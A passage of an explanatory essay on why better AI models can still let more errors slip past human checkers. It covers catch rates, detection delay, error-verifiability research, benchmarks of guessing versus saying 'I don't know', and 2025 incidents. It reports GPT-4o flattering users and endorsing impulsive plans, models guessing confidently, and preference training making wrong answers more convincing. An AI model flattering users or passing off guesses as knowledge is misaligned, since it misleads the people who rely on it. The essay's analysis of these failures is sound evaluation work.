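| Accuracy of the new model | Errors in 1,000 letters | Catch rate at which 20 still escape |
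|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80% |
| 92% | 80 | 75% |
| 94% | 60 | 67% |
| 96% | 40 | 50% |
| 98% | 20 | 0% |

At 98% accuracy, if the company still sends 1,000 letters, the staff could stop reading them and no more errors would get through than before. If the company uses the better model for 2,000 letters, up to 40 errors could get through.

Counting escaped errors treats a misspelled name like a wrongly rejected claim. To include severity, count each type of error separately and multiply the number that escape by the harm each one does. The same totals of 20 and 24 could break down like this:

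| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors made | 80 | 30 |
| Minor errors that escape | 12 | 18 |
| Serious errors made | 20 | 10 |
| Serious errors that escape | 8 | 6 |

If a serious error does 50 times as much harm as a minor one, the older model causes 412 units of harm and the newer one 318. More errors go unnoticed with the newer model, but it is still the better choice as long as a serious error does more than three times as much harm as a minor one. With a different mix of serious and minor errors, the newer model could do more harm than the older one, and an overall accuracy score doesn't show the mix.

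### Errors that repeat

A wrong letter usually harms one customer once. A wrong line in a program can do the same harm every day until somebody notices it, so the damage grows with the detection delay:

damage = harm per day × days until someone stops it

If an AI-written pricing rule overcharges 30 customers a day by £4 each, the overcharges total £120 after one day, £3,600 after 30 days and £43,800 after a year.

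The mean delay therefore matters more than the median. Suppose a company has ten such rules, and finds nine after a day and the last after a year. The median delay is one day, but the last rule accounts for 98% of the damage. A model that makes fewer mistakes can cost customers more if the mistakes take longer to find. Ten of these errors cost £2,400 if each lasts two days, while four cost £4,800 if each lasts ten days.

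### Do a model's reasons expose its errors?

The insurance example assumed that people catch a smaller share of a better model's errors. To catch an error, someone has to check the output and then recognise the mistake, and the share could fall at either step. If staff check half of the letters and recognise 80% of the errors in those, they catch 40% of all errors.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) introduced a measure of error verifiability, which is how well a model's stated reasons help a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

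A rater first judges each answer without seeing the reasons. This sorts the answers into four groups, right and wrong answers that the rater accepted and right and wrong answers that the rater rejected. A rater then judges the answers with the reasons shown. The score is the average of the shares judged correctly in the four groups, so a perfect score is 1. Someone who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the model is, because they judge all the right answers correctly and all the wrong ones incorrectly.

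The researchers tested 19 students on 40 answers to competition-style maths problems, half of which were wrong. Each student judged eight answers with the model's reasons and eight without, and could not use paper or a calculator. They were correct 83.6% of the time without the reasons (about 127 of 152 judgements) and 80.9% with them (about 123 of 152), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reasons apparently gave these students little help, perhaps because they had passed a maths test to take part and could often solve the problems themselves.

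Three small AI models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) did the rest of the rating, judging answers from seven models on five sets of questions. They agreed moderately with the students (kappa of about 0.5), so the results are only indirect evidence of what people would notice.

More accurate models often had lower verifiability scores, mainly because the raters accepted more of their wrong answers. There were exceptions, such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on competition maths, which got 90.3% of the answers right and also had the highest verifiability score.

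The published figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors would go unnoticed. They include separate catch rates for wrong answers that had fooled the raters when shown without the reasons and for wrong answers that had not. The overall catch rate should lie between the two.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers caught | Errors that escape, per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
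| School maths | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 60–76% | 52–90 |
| School maths | DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 7–26% | 30–38 |
| Competition maths | Llama 4 Maverick | 90.3% | 78–81% | 18–21 |
| Competition maths | Qwen3 | 98.0% | 0–18% | 17–20 |
| General knowledge | Qwen3 | 71.2% | 43–57% | 124–165 |
| General knowledge | Grok-4 | 71.6% | 7–20% | 228–263 |

On school maths, DeepSeek-V3 made less than a fifth as many errors as Llama 3.1 8B, but the number that escaped detection fell by a much smaller proportion. On competition maths, Qwen3 made about a fifth as many errors as Llama 4 Maverick, but about the same number escaped detection. On general knowledge, Qwen3 and Grok-4 were almost equally accurate, so someone comparing only their accuracy would miss that at least 60 more of Grok-4's errors escaped detection per 1,000 answers.

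The estimates for the most accurate models are imprecise because each set had only 200 questions and Qwen3 got just 2% of its competition maths answers wrong, leaving few errors to measure. Strong models also get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on hard questions, which small AI raters may be unable to judge whatever reasons they are shown. A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove that a strong model's reasons are more misleading, though the effect on a user who accepts the wrong answer is the same either way.

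Developers often use preference training to teach a model to produce the kind of answer that people or other models preferred in comparisons. Zhu and colleagues tested Tulu 3.1 8B, a small open model, on school maths before and after this training. When raters saw the model's reasons, they rejected 71.7% of the wrong answers that had fooled them without the reasons. After the training, that share fell to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made the text more fluent and so removed clues that something was wrong.

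The same training raised the model's accuracy from 65.9% to 82.2%. By the same rough calculation, between 44 and 97 errors per 1,000 answers would have gotten through before the training and between 31 and 71 afterwards, so the training probably did more good than harm. The drop also didn't extend to general knowledge questions, where the corresponding figure rose slightly, from 28.6% to 29.9%.

Rewriting the reasons more clearly did not reliably help the raters, and neither did adding expressions of doubt to the answers in which the model was least confident. Giving them new information worked better. For maths, a model compared the answer with its alternatives and pointed out disagreements. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the false ones. Both methods improved the scores, but the second requires a stronger model, and a user who has one might prefer to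 ask it in the first place.

### Attention to rare errors

People miss even obvious errors when they aren't looking for them. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. Participants detected about 33% of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. When watching the gauges was their only task, they detected most of the faults whether or not the reliability varied.

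This suggests that people stop looking for errors when a system performs steadily and they have something else to do, as in most office work. The result is weaker evidence that a more accurate system makes people less careful, because the large difference was between steady and changing reliability.

Experiments on rare targets test more directly how frequency affects detection. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

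In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) draws on similar research to argue that human checkers are unreliable. Attention fades over a long shift, and even experts overlook striking anomalies while concentrating on a routine task. The testers in Anthropic's experiment likewise became less likely to refuse a dangerous command later in a session.

Based on these studies, the catch rate will probably fall, but we can't predict by how much because none of them compared the same people using a weaker and a stronger language model at their jobs.

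### When accuracy wins anyway

A lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean more errors escape. In 1,000 pictures from the tool search, people would miss 35 of 500 tools when tools were common and 3 of 10 when they were rare. The miss rate was about four times as high when tools were rare, but the number of missed tools was more than 90% lower.

Even if staff become less careful, their miss rate can't exceed 100%. If they miss 20% of errors today, that rate can rise at most fivefold. So if a new model produces the same number of outputs with fewer than a fifth as many errors, fewer errors will get through. If staff already miss half, halving the errors is enough to guarantee that no more get through than do now.

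A better model is therefore fairly sure to reduce the errors that get through where people catch few to begin with, as with everyday questions of fact. The rerun of old ChatGPT prompts on newer models is an example. Where checking works well, abandoning it can outweigh the improvement in the model. If a team's tests and reviews catch 95% of coding errors, dropping them could raise the share that gets through from 5% to as much as 100%. A new model would have to make 20 times fewer errors than the last to offset that increase, and few do.

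### Guessing and saying "I don't know"

A model can also raise the catch rate by answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. The user sees at once that the answer is missing and can look elsewhere, but may not notice a wrong guess.

Ordinary accuracy tests give zero points for both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance. On a question with four options, a random guess scores a quarter of a point on average, so guessing always gives a better expected score than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, a random guess loses half a point on average, and answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer loses nine points, which might suit a question about a drug dose, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

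Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge that does penalise wrong answers. Its publisher, a company that compares AI models, also calculates how often a model guesses:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The company calls this the hallucination rate. In October 2026, it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, the company reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates cover only questions that the model failed to answer correctly, so they are not the shares of all answers that are wrong. The test also uses hard questions, and ones that had become too easy were removed.

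A model could reach a guessing rate of 0% by refusing to answer anything, so the company also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining the published figures shows roughly what happens to 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |
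| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |

Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on the test. It gave nine more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but almost five times as many wrong ones. Claude users would have to catch about 79% of its errors to let through as few as Gemini users who caught none. If nobody checks the answers, Claude is the better choice only when accepting a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. This may be true for a pub quiz, but it is very unlikely for a tax return.

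Declining to answer also has drawbacks. Users of Gemini 4 Carbon would have to look up more than a third of these questions themselves, and some would give up. Users may also take "I don't know" as reassurance, as some clinicians may have done when a system withheld its predictions.

Models have improved on this measure. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on an earlier version of the test in November 2025. It answered 53% of the questions correctly and guessed on 88% of the rest. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that OpenAI had cut this guessing rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. A model can therefore guess less without refusing questions it could have answered.

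An accuracy ranking can hide this kind of progress. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* describes a Google DeepMind test in which OpenAI's o3 declined 1.9% of the questions and its later model GPT-5 declined 13.3%. When they answered, o3 was right 58.2% of the time and GPT-5 64.3%. Of all the questions, o3 got about 57% right and GPT-5 about 56%, so o3 would rank slightly higher. But o3 gave about 41 wrong answers per 100 questions, ten more than GPT-5.

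### Faults that users noticed before the tests did

Developers run benchmarks and other tests before they release a model, and some keep testing afterwards. In two episodes in 2025, models passed these tests but users noticed something was wrong.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. People soon posted examples online. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, so the problem lasted about four days.

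OpenAI explained in its May account of the episode that the update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release, and it gave more weight to the good results. The trial may even have favoured flattery, because people who rate one reply at a time may well prefer the one that praises them. They can tell that the praise means nothing only after seeing several such replies or comparing theirs with other people's.

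Anthropic's faults lasted longer. In September 2025, it published an account of three technical problems that had made some of Claude's answers worse.

| Fault | Began | Anthropic's first fix | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | Some answers were worse than usual |
| Some servers had the wrong settings | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code had obvious errors |
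| A software change exposed a hidden compiler bug | 25 August | 4 September | The model sometimes failed to consider the most likely next word |

Users complained about bad answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, so some users had noticed the problem weeks before the company recognised a fault. Anthropic's tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen the problem.

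The first fault was also too rare for an ordinary benchmark to detect. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If the model normally gets 90% of test questions right and the fault halves its accuracy on affected requests, the overall score falls to 89.64%. Nobody would notice that drop on a test of 1,000 questions, where chance alone typically moves the score by about one percentage point. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of requests. On the same assumptions, the score would drop by about seven points, but only if the test questions went through the same servers as the users' requests.

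The users in these episodes noticed a change in the model's general behaviour, which is easier to notice than a single false fact. Neither company's account gives the share of bad answers that users recognised, and some people may have acted on flattering or faulty advice without complaining.

A model can score well on benchmarks and still leave users unhappy. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator thezvi describes mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, although it did very well on benchmarks. In thezvi's view, the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. This is one writer's reading of the feedback rather than a survey, but few benchmarks measure how well a model judges what users want.

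### Testing the person and the model together

Testing the model with the people who will use it, much as the Oxford study did for medical advice, is a more direct way to find out how many errors go unnoticed.

Radpour argues for this approach in response to a benchmark on laboratory safety, whose developers considered models unsafe if they identified less than 70% of hazards. If a researcher spots 80% of hazards, an AI system spots 70%, and their mistakes are independent, both miss 6% of hazards (0.20 × 0.30). A tired researcher who spots 50% would miss half alone but 15% with the system's help. By this reasoning, a system that fails the benchmark could still make a laboratory much safer.

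The calculation assumes that the system and the researcher make independent mistakes. Radpour acknowledges that the most dangerous situation is when people defer to wrong AI outputs, because the system and the person then miss the same hazards. If the researcher relaxes and spots only a third of the hazards that the system misses, the two together miss 0.30 × 0.67 = 20%, as many as the researcher would miss alone. A large drop is realistic, since radiologists' detection of cancers that their software missed fell by nearly half. The 6% figure also assumes that the researcher acts on every correct warning.

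Inspecting the laboratory before reading the system's list may not help the researcher much, judging by the radiologists who gave their own rating first.

A joint test also has to last long enough for people to get used to the system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, and found that only 51 dealt with how users' behaviour changes over repeated use. They propose assigning people at random to use the system throughout, never use it, start at different times or stop at different times. Suppose such a trial with doctors produced these results on day 100:

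| Doctors' access to the system | Correct decisions on day 100 |
|---|---|
| Never | 80% |
| For the first time that day | 86% |
| Every day | 82% |
| Every day until day 100, but not that day | 74% |

Doctors new to the system gain six percentage points from it. Doctors who have used it for months gain only two, so habit has reduced the gain by four. Those who lose access after months of use do six points worse than doctors who never had it, which suggests that their own skills have declined. A short trial would show only the six-point gain.

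Wang and Baiocchi designed the method for yes-or-no decisions, each with a single recommendation from a system that doesn't change during the trial. Chatbots rarely fit that description, and a developer may replace the model before day 100.

Rare errors also make joint tests slow. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, a participant has to review 1,000 outputs to encounter about ten errors, which takes 83 hours at five minutes each. Planting errors in a quarter of the outputs would save time, but the error rate would be unrealistically high, as in other planted-error experiments.

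Airport security partly solves this problem with software that occasionally inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener spots them, and then reveals the test. A hospital could similarly plant an occasional wrong dose in the drafts its doctors review and measure how often they catch it during ordinary work. It would need a dependable way to stop each planted error before the message reached a patient, because some doctors would miss the error and sign the draft.
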